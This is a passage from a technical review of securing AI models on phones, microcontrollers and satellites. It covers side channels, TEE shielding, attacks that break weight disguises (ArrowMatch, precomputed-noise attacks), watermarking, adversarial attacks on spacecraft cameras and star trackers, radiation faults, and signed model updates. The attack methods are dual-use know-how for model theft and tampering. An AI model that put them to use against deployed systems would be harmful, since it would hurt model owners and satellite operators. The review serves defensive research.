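Adding noise similarly increases the number of traces an attacker needs. Averaging N traces reduces random noise by a factor of √N, so ten times as much noise requires about 100 times as many traces. Shielding would block measurements from a distance, according to Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, but is less useful against someone who can open the case. Newer defences also need testing by outsiders, because *Double Strike* (2026) reports breaking one that relies on approximation.

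Developers can defend against timing attacks with constant-time execution, which makes every inference take equally long. A model then gains nothing by finishing easy inputs early: if a camera's model needs 10 milliseconds for an empty scene and 100 for a busy one, it would have to take 100 for both. Isakov and colleagues warn that this defeats the purpose of devices that save power by staying nearly idle until something happens. Constant timing also does not hide the architecture, because the total time still depends on the size of the network.

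Restricting profiling interfaces takes far fewer resources. Developers can remove runtime profiling from released software or limit it to trusted programs, though this makes faults harder to diagnose. Hiding the names of operations is a poor substitute, as the 97.2% result on the Mali processor shows. A TEE stops other software from reading the model but does not by itself hide memory-access patterns or emissions, and splitting a model between a TEE and ordinary memory gives attackers more ways to attack it.

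Many of these defences require too much computation or storage for microcontrollers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a finding by Huckelberry and colleagues that masking is too computationally demanding for such devices. Storing several versions of each layer is also difficult, since just two versions increased the digit-recognition model from 0.485 MB to 1.11 MB, more than the storage of many microcontrollers.

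Huckelberry and colleagues rate the severity of side-channel attacks on microcontrollers at 4.2 out of 10, because the attacks need physical access and considerable skill. They rate reading the memory through an exposed connection at 4.6, because it is easier and reveals just as much. Closing those connections should therefore come before defending against side channels.

### What applies to spacecraft

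After launch, nobody can hold a probe next to a satellite's chips, so anyone who wants to measure its power use or emissions directly has to do so while it is still on the ground. The longest distance in the experiments above was one metre, and even at that distance the researchers could not recover a usable set of weights.

The best opportunity for a side-channel attack is probably during testing, when the flight computer, or a matching copy of it, runs the real model in a laboratory. A person with that much access could often copy the model file directly, so side channels add most to the risk when the hardware decrypts the model internally and testers never see a readable copy. In that case, the operator should control access to the test hardware as strictly as access to the model, and erase the model before lending out or disposing of a board.

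An attacker can practise on commercial versions of the chips. *TPUXtract* lists electromagnetic attacks on two Zynq chips, which are SoC FPGAs like those in many small satellites. One attack recovered a network with one-bit weights, and the other recovered a larger network's general structure and the weights of its first two layers. To recover a particular operator's weights, the attacker must still measure a chip that is running that operator's model.

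An attacker who can't get physically close to a satellite in orbit could instead tamper with a board in the supply chain before launch, adding a circuit that monitors power use from inside the satellite. The circuit would have to collect a great many power traces and send the results to the ground unnoticed, which would be a lot of effort to reveal one model.

Shared hardware is a more practical concern. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on cloud FPGAs that stole other users' inputs by measuring power use remotely. A customer renting part of such a chip on a satellite might attempt the same. Separate memory regions, like those on Φsat-2, stop one application from disrupting another, but they do not necessarily hide differences in timing or power use.

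If a satellite runs only its operator's own software, an attacker would have to break into the satellite to use these channels. An operator that accepts other people's applications can deny them profiling tools and precise timers, and can avoid running them alongside a confidential model. Running them separately takes up computing time, which is scarce on a satellite with limited power and cooling.

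## Tests of protections on devices

Encryption alone does not protect a running model from the device's owner, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) can. TEEs run models slowly, and several of the shortcuts researchers used to speed them up were insecure.

### How a TEE protects inference

Many phones have TrustZone, the TEE built into Arm processors. It divides the device into a normal side, which runs the main operating system and apps, and a secure side, which runs its own small operating system and a few trusted programs. A hardware controller blocks the normal side from reading secure memory, even when an attacker has taken over the main operating system.

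To run a model on the secure side, the device fetches the encrypted file from storage, decrypts it with a key that only the trusted inference program may use, and returns only the answer. A TEE is meant to stop an attacker from reading the weights, but the phone's owner can still query the model and train an imitation on its answers, as Ren and colleagues did with the smile-detecting app.

Language models need far more memory than the small jobs TEE software usually handles. At 8 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 8 GB. Reserving that much permanently would use at least a third of the memory in even the best-equipped phones, so the system has to claim the memory when a request arrives. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting delay with Llama-3-8B in *TZ-LLM*. TrustZone can protect only unbroken blocks of memory, so the system had to move other programs'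 data out of the way, which took up to 4.2 seconds. Starting the inference engine took 2.3 seconds and decryption took 0.9. Including the time needed to read the model file from storage, the total delay before the model began work was 11.6 seconds.

The lack of an accelerator slowed processing much more. Phones usually assign their neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for AI models, to the normal side. Without it, the secure side took 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The NPU on the test board processed prompts 12.5 times as fast, which would cut this to about 13 seconds.

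Sharing the NPU between the secure and non-secure sides adds risk and delay. Its driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and any bug in it would become a bug on the secure side. Switching the NPU from one full driver to another took 32 milliseconds each time.

### Keeping the whole model inside

Wang, Shi and colleagues built TZ-LLM, a system that reduces both delays. An engine uses a model's layers in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM can load and decrypt the next layers while the processors work on the current ones. TZ-LLM also keeps some early layers ready between requests when the phone has spare memory. Most of the NPU driver stays outside the TEE. Only about 1,000 lines run inside it, and they check each secure job before starting it.

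The researchers tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 GB of memory, using llama.cpp and four language models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights. In everyday tasks such as chat, the first token arrived 76–91% sooner than with a basic TEE design without an NPU.

TZ-LLM's overhead depends on whether the unprotected model used for comparison is already in memory. Compared with an unprotected model that also had to load from storage, TZ-LLM lengthened the wait for the first token by 5.2–28.3% on average across the tested tasks and slowed later tokens by 1.3–4.9%. With 128-token prompts, the wait grew by as much as 55%, because claiming memory and decrypting the weights overlapped only partly with the other work. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the overhead reached 8.5 times for some prompts but was only 13–19% for 512-token prompts. The overhead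 would affect an app that answers short questions more than one that summarises long documents.

Wang, Shi and colleagues argue from the design of TZ-LLM that it is secure, but they did not test it with attacks. They consider an attacker who controls the operating system and tries to read secure memory, misuse another device that can access memory directly, or feed false results to the TEE. They exclude side channels, physical attacks and attacks that only stop the model from running. TrustZone does not encrypt the data in the memory chips, so someone who can read the chips directly may still recover the weights. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe another design, GuardiaNN, that keeps the model encrypted in those chips.

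TZ-LLM exposes the size of each tensor and the duration of each NPU job to the normal side, which could reveal the model's architecture but not its weights. It also runs llama.cpp inside the TEE and trusts it, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in that copy could probably read the model, although the secure operating system would still protect other trusted programs.

### Shielding only selected parts

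Many designs put only part of the model in the TEE and run the rest on the phone's faster processors. DarkneTZ shields the last layers and Serdab the first ones. If the developer started from a public model, an attacker can replace the shielded part by combining the exposed weights with that public model and training the result on a small number of the private model's answers.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, chose what to shield by estimating how much each tensor would help such an attacker. Their score for a tensor is

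I = C × (1 − s),

where C is the average contribution of its weights to reducing the training error, and s measures how closely the private and public models attend to the same parts of a picture. If C is 0.5 and s is 0.9, the score is only 0.05, because the public model already gives the attacker most of what the tensor does. If s is 0.2, the score rises to 0.4. The researchers shielded the highest-scoring tensors until a simulated thief did at most about one percentage point better than against a fully shielded model.

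For one image model, ResNet18, shielding about 8% of the weights was enough to match full shielding. DarkneTZ shielded more than 85% of the same model's weights but protected it less well, so the choice of weights mattered more than the number.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues tested TensorShield with four image models on a HiKey960, a development board with phone hardware, and a Raspberry Pi 3B+. They enlarged the boards' secure memory, but only to 64 MB and 32 MB respectively. On the HiKey960, TensorShield was on average 4.3 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE, and up to 16.9 times as fast. With ResNet18 and the largest images, it cut inference time from 3.8 seconds to 0.9.

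The paper's best-known figure is that TensorShield ran up to 25 times faster than GroupCover, which disguises all the main weights and sends them to the graphics processor. That figure does not show how TensorShield compares with no protection, but the energy measurements do. TensorShield used 7% more energy than unprotected inference on the HiKey960's graphics processor, and 61% more than unprotected inference on the Raspberry Pi's ordinary processor.

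Sun, Jiang and colleagues tested attacks that tried to copy the model's abilities and membership inference attacks, which tried to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. The attacks were, respectively, 1.03 and 1.00 times as accurate as they were against a fully shielded model. These are good results, but the researchers chose which tensors to shield by simulating the same copying attack, so a different attack might find more in the exposed weights. They left extending the method to language models for later work.

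With TEESlice, the developer avoids some of this uncertainty by deciding what to hide before training. The developer keeps a public model as the backbone, adds small private parts and trains only those. The TEE holds the private parts, and the backbone outside it contains only what an attacker could already download. The method does not suit a finished model, because the developer has to change both the model and how it is trained.

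### Disguises that a public model can undo

Other designs let an untrusted graphics processor compute with a disguised copy of the private weights. A layer's weights form a grid, and the TEE might shuffle the grid's columns and multiply each one by a secret number. If it multiplies a column by 3, the processor's result for that column is three times too large, so the TEE divides the result by 3 and moves it back to its original position. Undoing the disguise takes far less work than calculating the layer. For a grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the processor does about a million multiplications per token, while the TEE does about a thousand divisions to undo the scaling.

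Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Game of Arrows* why disguises of this kind fail. Each column of weights is a vector, with a length and a direction. Shuffling reorders the columns and multiplication changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. Training a public model for a new use changes the directions only slightly, so the disguised weights still point in nearly the same directions as the public ones.

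The researchers' attack, ArrowMatch, exploits this resemblance. They tested it against five disguises on four models and seven datasets. Relative to an attacker who could only query the model, ArrowMatch scored 1.67, and an attacker with unprotected weights scored 1.70. The disguises therefore provided almost no protection. Designers should assume that an attacker has the public model theirs came from, and test whether the disguise hides every similarity between the two models.

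Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed a fix, ArrowCloak, which adds a mask to each column to change its direction. Under the ArrowMatch attack, a model protected this way leaked only 10% more than it would with full shielding. Inference took 46% longer than with the same split and no disguise, but was 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. These timings come from Intel SGX, a TEE for PCs and servers, so they may not hold for phones.

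*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports an attack that breaks the repair, ArrowCloak, about a year after it appeared. ArrowCloak builds the masks for all the columns from one shared vector, which leaves a pattern across the grid even though each column points in a new direction. Its designers had linked its security to a well-known hard problem in cryptography, but that link protects users only if breaking ArrowCloak requires solving the problem, and evidently it does not.

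Other schemes may have similar weaknesses. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes several, including ArrowCloak and LoRO, as heuristic combinations of algebraic tricks. Xiong (2025) reports in *LoRO* that protected inference takes 1.49 times as long as unprotected inference, compared with 112 times for inference shielded by a TEE. This gap explains why developers keep trying obfuscation. But TZ-LLM's much smaller overhead shows that giving the TEE an accelerator can remove most of the delay without exposing any weights.

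Wang, Guan and colleagues argue in *SLIM* that existing disguises with security guarantees are slow because they call the TEE so often, while the fast ones are insecure. *Amulet* (2025) describes a scheme that needs only two exchanges with the TEE per inference and offers a security proof for the whole model. Given what happened to ArrowCloak, outside cryptographers should examine such a proof before a company relies on it.

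### Noise that repeats

Some designs also hide the data that they send to the graphics processor. The TEE adds random noise n to the data x, and the processor multiplies the sum by the weights W:

(x + n)W = xW + nW.

The TEE then subtracts nW to get the correct result, xW. But calculating nW for new noise takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE offloads. To save time, designers generate a few noise patterns, calculate nW for each in advance, and mix them in different proportions for each inference.

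*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that this shortcut breaks the protection. Each mixture looks random on its own, but all of them come from the same few patterns, so an attacker who watches many inferences can learn enough to remove the disguise. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model in about six minutes, and the paper reports that it scales to models with 405 billion weights. Unlike ArrowMatch, the attack does not need a public model, and it works even if the TEE has no flaws.

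The same shortcut undermines checks on the graphics processor's work. In Soter and TSQP, the TEE hides test inputs among the real data to catch false results. Soter prepares ten test inputs and their correct outputs at the start, then mixes them to make new ones. An attacker who can recognise these mixtures can return correct results for them and falsify everything else.

Reusing stored noise is effectively reusing a secret key, which cryptographers have long warned against. A designer has to generate new noise for every inference and count the time this takes in any claim about speed. If inference is then too slow, the design needs another kind of protection.

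Companies now have a clearer case for putting the whole model in the TEE, if the hardware allows it, or for exposing only weights that are already public, than for other partial designs. The published attacks don't show that every partial design is insecure, but they do show that withstanding existing attacks is weak evidence that a design will withstand the next one.

### Making a copy hard to find or use

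Developers can also protect a model without a TEE by obfuscating it, or disguising its structure or weights so that a copied file is hard to understand. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe ModelObfuscator, which renames parts of the model, hides its weights and adds extra layers and connections. It made inference about 1% slower, but used about 20% more working memory and added 3.2 to 59.8 MB to the app. For a small model, 59.8 MB could be many times the size of the original model file.

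The researchers who built ModelObfuscator later found that someone watching the app as it runs can still recover the model. Their next tool, DynaMO, changes related steps together so that each looks wrong on its own. It reduced the share of extractable weights from 98.76% to 52.52% but used 28.1% more memory. Another of their tools, CustomDLCoder, replaces the model file with program code, much as a compiler does. With all these methods, a patient observer can still follow the calculation because the app must produce the correct answer.

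NNSplitter combines obfuscation with a TEE. It alters about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the correct values in secure hardware. The exposed part was only 10% accurate on its own. This low accuracy does not by itself show that the model is safe, because nearly all the original weights remain and an attacker might still repair the model by training it.

Authorisation ties a model to the app meant to use it. MMGuard does this by deriving a key from the app's signature and storing the weights in a form that only this key can restore. Huang, Zheng and colleagues point out that this step, like MMGuard's hash check, depends on code that the phone's owner can study or change.

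### Proving theft afterwards

A watermark can help prove that a model was stolen, but it does not prevent the theft. *THEMIS* describes a tool that lets an app store add watermarks to finished models without the developer's training data. The tool makes small changes to the weights so that the model gives secret answers to a few secret inputs, which is technically a backdoor used for the owner's benefit. The store can later run those inputs through a suspicious app and compare the answers, even if the thief has encrypted the model.

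Suppose a model sorts pictures into ten categories and the store has ten secret pictures. If the watermark works 80% of the time, a stolen copy should give about eight of the ten secret answers. An unrelated model that chose categories at random would give eight or more about once in 2.7 million tries. But real models that are similar can make similar mistakes, so the store should also test the pictures on models known to be unrelated.

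The researchers tested the tool on three common image models and four datasets. Its watermarks worked more than 80% of the time. But adding a watermark could reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs by up to 12.76% when the tool had no list of the model's categories. The study included apps that recognise skin cancer, for which such a loss might do more harm than theft of the model.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues warn that a thief may weaken the watermark by converting the model to another format or changing how the app presents its answers. Methods for removing backdoors, such as adding noise to the weights, might also weaken it. The owner also has to find the stolen copy before testing it, and a company that uses a copied model only on its own computers may never be noticed.

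A watermark is most useful against a rival who sells a product containing the stolen model. It does not help against a fraudster who copies a face-checking model to practise fooling it, because the harm is done before anyone could prove the theft.

### Integrity checks for very small devices

On a microcontroller, secure boot can check the model only at start-up, and a sensor may then run for months without restarting. The device can repeat the check while running. If it hashes 1 MB per second, checking a 250 KB model takes a quarter of a second. If inference takes a tenth of a second, checking before every inference makes each answer take 3.5 times as long. Checking once a minute uses only about 0.4% of the processor's time, but a changed model could give wrong answers for up to a minute.

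*Michscan* (2025) proposes using a side channel as a defence, by recording a microcontroller's power use while it runs the genuine model and comparing later measurements with that record. A change to the weights or architecture should alter the pattern. The check requires no access to the model and no special test inputs, which suits a device whose owner has only licensed the model. But someone has to make the original record in a trusted place before the device goes into use, and would presumably have to make a new one after every model update.

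In *Verifiable and confidential DNN inference on low-end edge devices*, Khalil Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) present VECODI, which aims to let a remote party verify that an answer came from the right model and to keep the model confidential, even if an attacker may control the device. They object that existing designs put inference software and parts of the model into the TEE, which adds overhead and means that the code everyone has to trust changes with each application.

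*Lightweight Security-by-Design for TinyML Models in Constrained Embedded Environments* points out that most work on small devices deals with one kind of attack at a time and considers security only after compressing the model. Its design combines a cryptographic integrity check with a monitor for drift (gradual change in the data or the model's behaviour) and adjusts its defences while running. The researchers tested the combination on a real microcontroller, where the protections must share the model's small memory.

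### What each protection covers

The overheads in the table come from different devices and comparisons, so readers cannot use them to rank the protections. The rows on patching, error correction, masking and release tests draw on the experiments in earlier sections.

| Threat | Protection | Effect | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Patching and sandboxing the engine | Removes known flaws and limits damage from others | Not measured |
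| Tampering | MMGuard's hash check | Stops a changed model from starting, unless the phone's owner removes the check | 449 ms at start-up, on average |
| Tampering | Error correction in graphics memory | Repairs single flipped bits | AI programs 3–10% slower; about 6.5% of memory |
| Tampering and extraction | Whole model in a TEE (TZ-LLM) | Keeps other software from reading or changing the model | First token 5.2–28.3% later; later tokens 1.3–4.9% slower |
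| Extraction | Selected tensors in a TEE (TensorShield) | Nearly matched full shielding in tests on image models | 7% more energy on a phone board; 61% more on a Raspberry Pi |
| Extraction | Disguised weights (ArrowCloak) | Resisted ArrowMatch, but a 2026 attack breaks it | 46% slower than the same split without a disguise |
| Extraction | Obfuscation (DynaMO) | Cut extractable weights from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
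| Extraction, after the theft | Watermarking (THEMIS) | Helps prove ownership | Up to 12.76% lower accuracy |
| Side channels | Masking | Weakens the link between power use and weights | 5.9 times the chip area and 3.5% slower, in one design |
| Slowdowns | Comparing energy and speed before release | Detects a model that an attacker made slower in training | Not measured |

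## Simulations and bench tests for spacecraft

Researchers seldom get to attack a real satellite, so most experiments on spacecraft security use simulators, scale models or development boards. *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (2026), a review covering small satellites, lists one testbed made from real satellite hardware as a rare exception, but it reproduces the conditions of space only to a limited extent.

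### Attacks inside a simulated flight computer

NASA's core Flight System (cFS) is open-source software for a spacecraft's main computer. Its applications, such as those for navigation or the camera, exchange messages over a shared channel called the software bus. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024) carried out two attacks in a simulation that combined cFS with OnAIR, a NASA platform for trying out AI programs alongside flight software.

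One attack targeted a program that helps guide a landing rocket. The researchers trained the program on sensor data from a flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard to predict changes in velocity. Their malware then raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and retrained the program. The mean squared error was close to zero at a suitable learning rate but rose as high as 8.8 × 10²⁵ after the attack.

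That number is less alarming than it looks because a learning rate that is too high makes each training step overshoot, and the researchers' program also failed at high learning rates without any malware. Predictions that are wrong by trillions would fail a crude plausibility check. The attack also works only if the model is retrained afterwards. Spacecraft have traditionally carried models that were already trained, though Thummala and colleagues expect training in orbit to become common. They also assumed that the attacker had already broken into the ground systems and could rewrite the spacecraft's storage.

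For the other attack, they used footage from the Perseverance rover's descent to Mars and a crater-finding model in place of the rover's own navigation system. Malware added random noise to each frame before it reached the model, which then failed to find the craters. The researchers show this in pictures but give no accuracy figure. They tested no protections against either attack, but recommend filtering inputs, monitoring the model's performance and requiring strong authentication.

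Both attacks require an intruder who already has extensive access. Thummala and colleagues point out that such an intruder has little need for subtlety and could simply delete the model, so it matters whether the flight software can contain a malicious application. Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust Without Boundaries* with five experiments in NOS3, a NASA spacecraft simulator. They found that cFS loads applications without checking signatures and runs them all in one shared region of memory, where any application can restart the others or change the spacecraft's clock. Such actions are hard to distinguish from normal behaviour.

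More than 40 NASA missions have used cFS, and Vanlyssel and colleagues found similar weaknesses in other open-source flight software. Unless a mission adds its own barriers, such as an operating system with stronger isolation, an AI application from an outside supplier needs as much scrutiny as the flight software itself.

### Misleading a camera during an approach

A spacecraft that docks with a satellite or removes debris has to know its target's position and orientation. In an ESA-funded project, Wang, Aouf and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate both from camera images (*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, 2023). They simulated an approach to the satellite Jason-1 from 60 metres away to 10. Without an attack, the estimates were off by an average of about 0.49 metres and 0.68 degrees.

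The researchers then used gradients to alter 5 to 20 consecutive frames, and counted an attack as successful if the spacecraft missed its stopping point. Longer attacks and attacks at closer range generally worked better. At a strength of 0.05, on a scale where 0 leaves the picture unchanged and 1 badly distorts it, 20-frame attacks succeeded from 50 metres or less, but 10-frame attacks succeeded only from 20 metres or less.

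The results were uneven, however. Attacks at a strength of 0.05 succeeded in ten combinations of distance and duration, those at 0.1 in only two, and those at 0.01 in none. The simulated guidance system also acted directly on each estimate. A real spacecraft could check the estimate against its other sensor readings and its expected motion, which would probably make it harder to mislead.

The researchers trained a second network to detect attacks by examining how much each of 1,000 internal features contributed to an estimate. An altered picture can change these contributions even when it looks normal to a person. The detector classified 99.21% of frames correctly in simulation. Its accuracy was 96.29% on laboratory photographs of a one-ninth scale model of Jason-1, taken with a camera on a robot arm. The researchers added the attacks to these photographs by computer, although ResearchPlus,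 which carries the university's summary of the project, calls the test "real-world validation".

At 99.21% accuracy, the detector would still give about 20 wrong answers in a 2,500-frame approach. Errors can be missed attacks or false alarms, but if nobody is attacking the mission, any errors would be false alarms. Wang, Aouf and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same type of attack, so an attacker who designs around it might succeed more often. They do not say how a spacecraft should correct its estimate after an alarm.

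They also do not show how an attacker could carry out the attack physically. This matters because a digital attacker needs access to images inside the satellite, whereas a physical attacker needs access only to the scene the camera sees, according to *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021). In a docking, that scene is mostly the other satellite, so a physical attacker would probably have to alter that satellite's surface before launch.

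### A star tracker that lies

A star tracker is a sensor that works out which way a satellite is pointing by comparing the stars in view with a catalogue. The flight computer uses the tracker's readings to control reaction wheels, which turn the satellite. In *The Compromised Satellite Peripheral Dilemma*, McAmis, Willison and colleagues (2026) simulated a cFS satellite whose star tracker contained malicious firmware, as might happen if an attacker compromised its supplier. They simulated all the hardware in software, and the satellite's controller was a conventional program with no AI.

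The researchers tested two common protections. The first, a limit checker, can switch off a sensor whose readings change too much, too little or at the wrong times. The second combines readings from three star trackers, one of them malicious. The table shows the pointing error that built up during a turn, in radians multiplied by seconds. An error of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) that lasts 10 seconds adds 5 to the total.

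| Situation | One star tracker | Three star trackers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, suitable limits | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| False readings that stay within the limits | 161–230 | 74–157 |
| Correct readings delayed and sent in pairs, which the checker tolerates | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Correct readings delayed and sent in pairs, which make the checker switch off the tracker | 192 | 5.2 |

False readings kept the satellite from ever reaching its target orientation, even when two of the three trackers were uncompromised. The compromised tracker's changes were small enough to pass the limit checker. Tighter limits switched off uncompromised trackers and caused failures even without an attack.

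The delayed readings were much less harmful. With a single tracker, the limit checker did more damage than the attack, because it switched off the tracker and left the satellite without a reading. With three trackers, the turn took only about 3.4% longer. Redundancy largely worked in this case, although McAmis and colleagues warn that even a delay this small could sometimes be catastrophic.

A system could also compare the trackers with one another and reject the one that disagrees. McAmis and colleagues accept that this would stop their attack, but not one that compromised most of the trackers. Their checks took up 51 of the 176 slots in the limit checker's default table before they added any for power or temperature.

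An AI controller would depend on the same kind of sensors. *LeLaR* (2025) reports the first in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based attitude controller, a neural network that turns sensor measurements into commands for the satellite's actuators. Protecting the network's weights would not prevent false measurements from producing wrong commands.

### When radiation flips a bit

Satellite data can also change without an attacker. A charged particle that passes through a memory chip leaves a trail of electric charge, which can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This error, called a single-event upset, lasts until something overwrites the wrong value, and it does not damage the memory cell. Other particle strikes can make a chip stop responding or destroy it.

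Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-NEureka*, cite a rate for low Earth orbit of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ upsets per bit per day. CloudScout's 2.1 MB model contains about 16.8 million bits, so at that rate it would suffer

16,800,000 × 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.0084 upsets a day,

or one roughly every four months. A 16 GB memory would suffer about 64 a day. In the much higher geostationary orbit, an extreme solar event can raise the rate to 10⁻² per bit per day, which would flip about 168,000 of the model's bits in a day. Actual rates vary widely with the chip and the orbit.

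Most upsets probably do little harm to a cloud detector. Lange, Fontana and colleagues (2024) worked with engineers at AIKO, which develops AI for spacecraft, on *Machine Learning in Space*. They trained three copies of U-Net, the type of model the engineers use for cloud detection, and flipped randomly chosen bits in the weights, one at a time. Most of the 19,800 flips had a negligible effect on accuracy. The most harmful ones changed a weight's exponent in the first or last layers, while some flips in the less important digits improved performance.

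Hong and colleagues found that a single flip can destroy a model's accuracy, which seems to conflict with this result, but they were looking for the most damaging bits. Even if half the weights have one such bit among their 32, a random flip will hit one only once in 64 attempts on average. In an earlier study of space-related faults, it took 700 flipped bits to reduce a model to guessing, a number AIKO's engineers considered unlikely even in space.

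Lange and colleagues also simulated radiation damage to the pictures. Isolated bright pixels had little effect, but streaks and fixed patterns of noise reduced accuracy more as they became stronger. The mild effect of random bright pixels does not show that a model would resist attacks, because an attacker can sometimes fool a model by changing one carefully chosen pixel. Lange and colleagues warn that defences against adversarial inputs can lower normal accuracy, which may not be worthwhile if radiation is the only concern.

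These results come from changing numbers in software on a desktop computer. Real particles can also affect the processor or the intermediate results. Researchers can test this by placing a chip in a particle beam, as in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), where an FPGA ran a small neural network under continuous neutron irradiation. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes that beam tests are more realistic than simulations but reveal less about how a fault spreads, because researchers can observe few of the signals inside the chip.

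Lange and colleagues reviewed 63 papers on satellite AI. Of these, 29 never mentioned radiation, and only three tested a way to make models more resistant to natural hazards in space.

### An accelerator that checks its own work

A satellite loses little if it misjudges one cloudy picture, but an error during collision avoidance could destroy it. Safe-NEureka is an accelerator design that can switch between error-tolerant and safety-critical tasks.

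The accelerator divides its 16 processing units into two halves. In performance mode, the halves work on different parts of the input. In redundancy mode, both do the same calculation one clock cycle apart, and the accelerator compares the results before saving them. If the results differ, it repeats only the affected part. In both modes, three copies of the control circuit vote on each step, and error correction protects the data in memory.

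Tedeschi and colleagues injected 100,000 simulated faults in each test, one per run. Redundancy mode cut the share of runs with a wrong result from 6.5–7.6% to 0.20–0.25%. Most of the remaining failures began in the voting or error-correction circuits. The researchers tested a detailed circuit design, but did not test a manufactured chip or expose one to radiation.

The protected design takes up 15% more chip area than the original. On a typical layer, redundancy mode reduced throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%, while performance mode reduced them by 5% and 11%. A satellite could therefore limit these losses by using redundancy mode only for critical work.

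### Why redundancy need not stop an attacker

Redundancy works against radiation because random faults rarely affect two copies in the same way. Suppose three computers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of giving a wrong answer. The chance that at least two are wrong at once is about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003,

or three in a million. A majority vote is then very reliable.

If an attacker replaces the model file, both halves of Safe-NEureka receive the same tampered weights and calculate the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the attack. Error correction also misses tampered weights that are written to memory in the normal way, because the hardware calculates new check bits to match whatever software writes.

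Even independent copies may not be enough, as the star-tracker test showed. A random fault often produces an obviously wrong value, but an attacker can choose values that pass every check. A system that averages headings of 10, 10 and 40 degrees gets 20, even though two of the three sensors are right. Taking the middle value gives the correct heading of 10, but this method is reliable only while most of the sensors are uncompromised. Buying sensors from several suppliers makes it less likely that one attacker controls the majority.

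Satellites therefore need separate protection against tampering, such as signed models.

### AegisSat: protecting a satellite from start-up to update

AegisSat, by Li, Novruzov and colleagues, combines several protections against tampering on SoC FPGAs. It begins with secure boot, in which code built permanently into the chip checks the signature on the first piece of start-up software. Each piece then checks the next, up to the operating system and the FPGA's configuration. The chip stores a hash of the public key in write-once fuses. If a check fails, the satellite can load a "golden image", a trusted configuration stored in read-only memory.

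While the satellite is running, TrustZone isolates the cryptographic keys and update checks from ordinary software, and hardware firewalls limit which parts of memory the reconfigurable logic can reach. AI inference runs outside TrustZone's protected area, so the design protects the update process better than it protects the model's weights from a compromised operating system.

Each update carries a signature, a sequence number and a timestamp, so an attacker cannot alter it or resend an old one. The satellite stores the update in protected memory and checks it before activating it. It also runs known test inputs through the new version and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If the update makes the system unstable, a watchdog timer restores the golden image.

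The signature and a few test inputs are unlikely to reveal a backdoor that was in the model before the operator signed it. The golden image also keeps any flaws it had at launch, so an attacker who can force the satellite back to it might be able to exploit them. Operators could reduce this risk by limiting the image to what the satellite needs to contact the ground and install a current version. Attackers may also be able to use future quantum computers to forge the signatures AegisSat relies on, which matters because satellites can stay in service for many years.

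The researchers built a prototype on a ZCU102, a development board with the kind of chip that many published satellite designs use. They divided its rewirable logic into a fixed control region and two user regions. One user region held a neural network with a single convolution layer and an input of 6 by 6 values, and the other held a circuit that shifts bits left or right.

One program on the board acted as the ground station, and another, inside TrustZone, acted as the satellite. The ground station program encrypted and sent a new circuit, and the satellite program decrypted it, verified it and loaded it into the chosen region. This took an average of 495 milliseconds for the neural network and 528 milliseconds for the shift circuit, over 25 trials each.

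Half a second is a short interruption for most satellites, but the figures are of little use for estimating delays with larger models. The shift circuit took longer although it used far fewer of the chip's basic logic blocks, so the time does not depend only on the amount of logic. The researchers also did not time the same updates without protection, so their results do not show how much delay the security added.

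The test shows that the parts can work together on one chip. It did not take place in orbit or expose the board to radiation, and the researchers reported no attempt to break in. They also reported no trial of a forged or interrupted update, so the rollback feature remains largely unproven. Before adopting AegisSat, an operator should test it on the ground with a bad signature, an old version, a power cut halfway through an update and a new model that crashes.

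### Updating models in orbit

SateLight, the update system on BUPT-2, has had more realistic tests. Its developers tried it on ten applications in six programming languages and carried out a live update in orbit (Li, Zhang and colleagues). *SateLight* (2025) explains that the system keeps software in layers and returns to the last stable layer only when it detects a failure. A malicious update that installs and runs without errors would not trigger a rollback, so the satellite must also check signatures.

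The radio link limits how quickly an operator can replace a compromised model. LeLaR's network, at about 105 kB, would take about eight seconds to send at 100 kilobits per second, whereas a 1 GB model would take 22 hours of contact time. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that slow uplinks cannot carry updates to models of that size even if the operator sends only the changes. For a large model, keeping a verified earlier version on board may therefore be the only quick way to recover.

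Operators must also notice when a model needs replacing, even if that model decides which images they see. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the satellite always send a sample of images chosen without the model's help. The system verifies a new model before letting it decide again which data to keep. In a simulated disaster-monitoring task, it delivered 14.3% more critical observations than a simpler rule-based system with the same radio budget. It is designed for models that become less accurate as conditions change, but the independent sample could also help expose tampering.

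*On-Orbit Space AI* (2026) recommends signed versions, staged release, rollback and continued monitoring. Few operators have such procedures in place, and the paper predicts that many AI systems in orbit will remain limited to giving advice until these procedures become routine.

### Satellites with several customers

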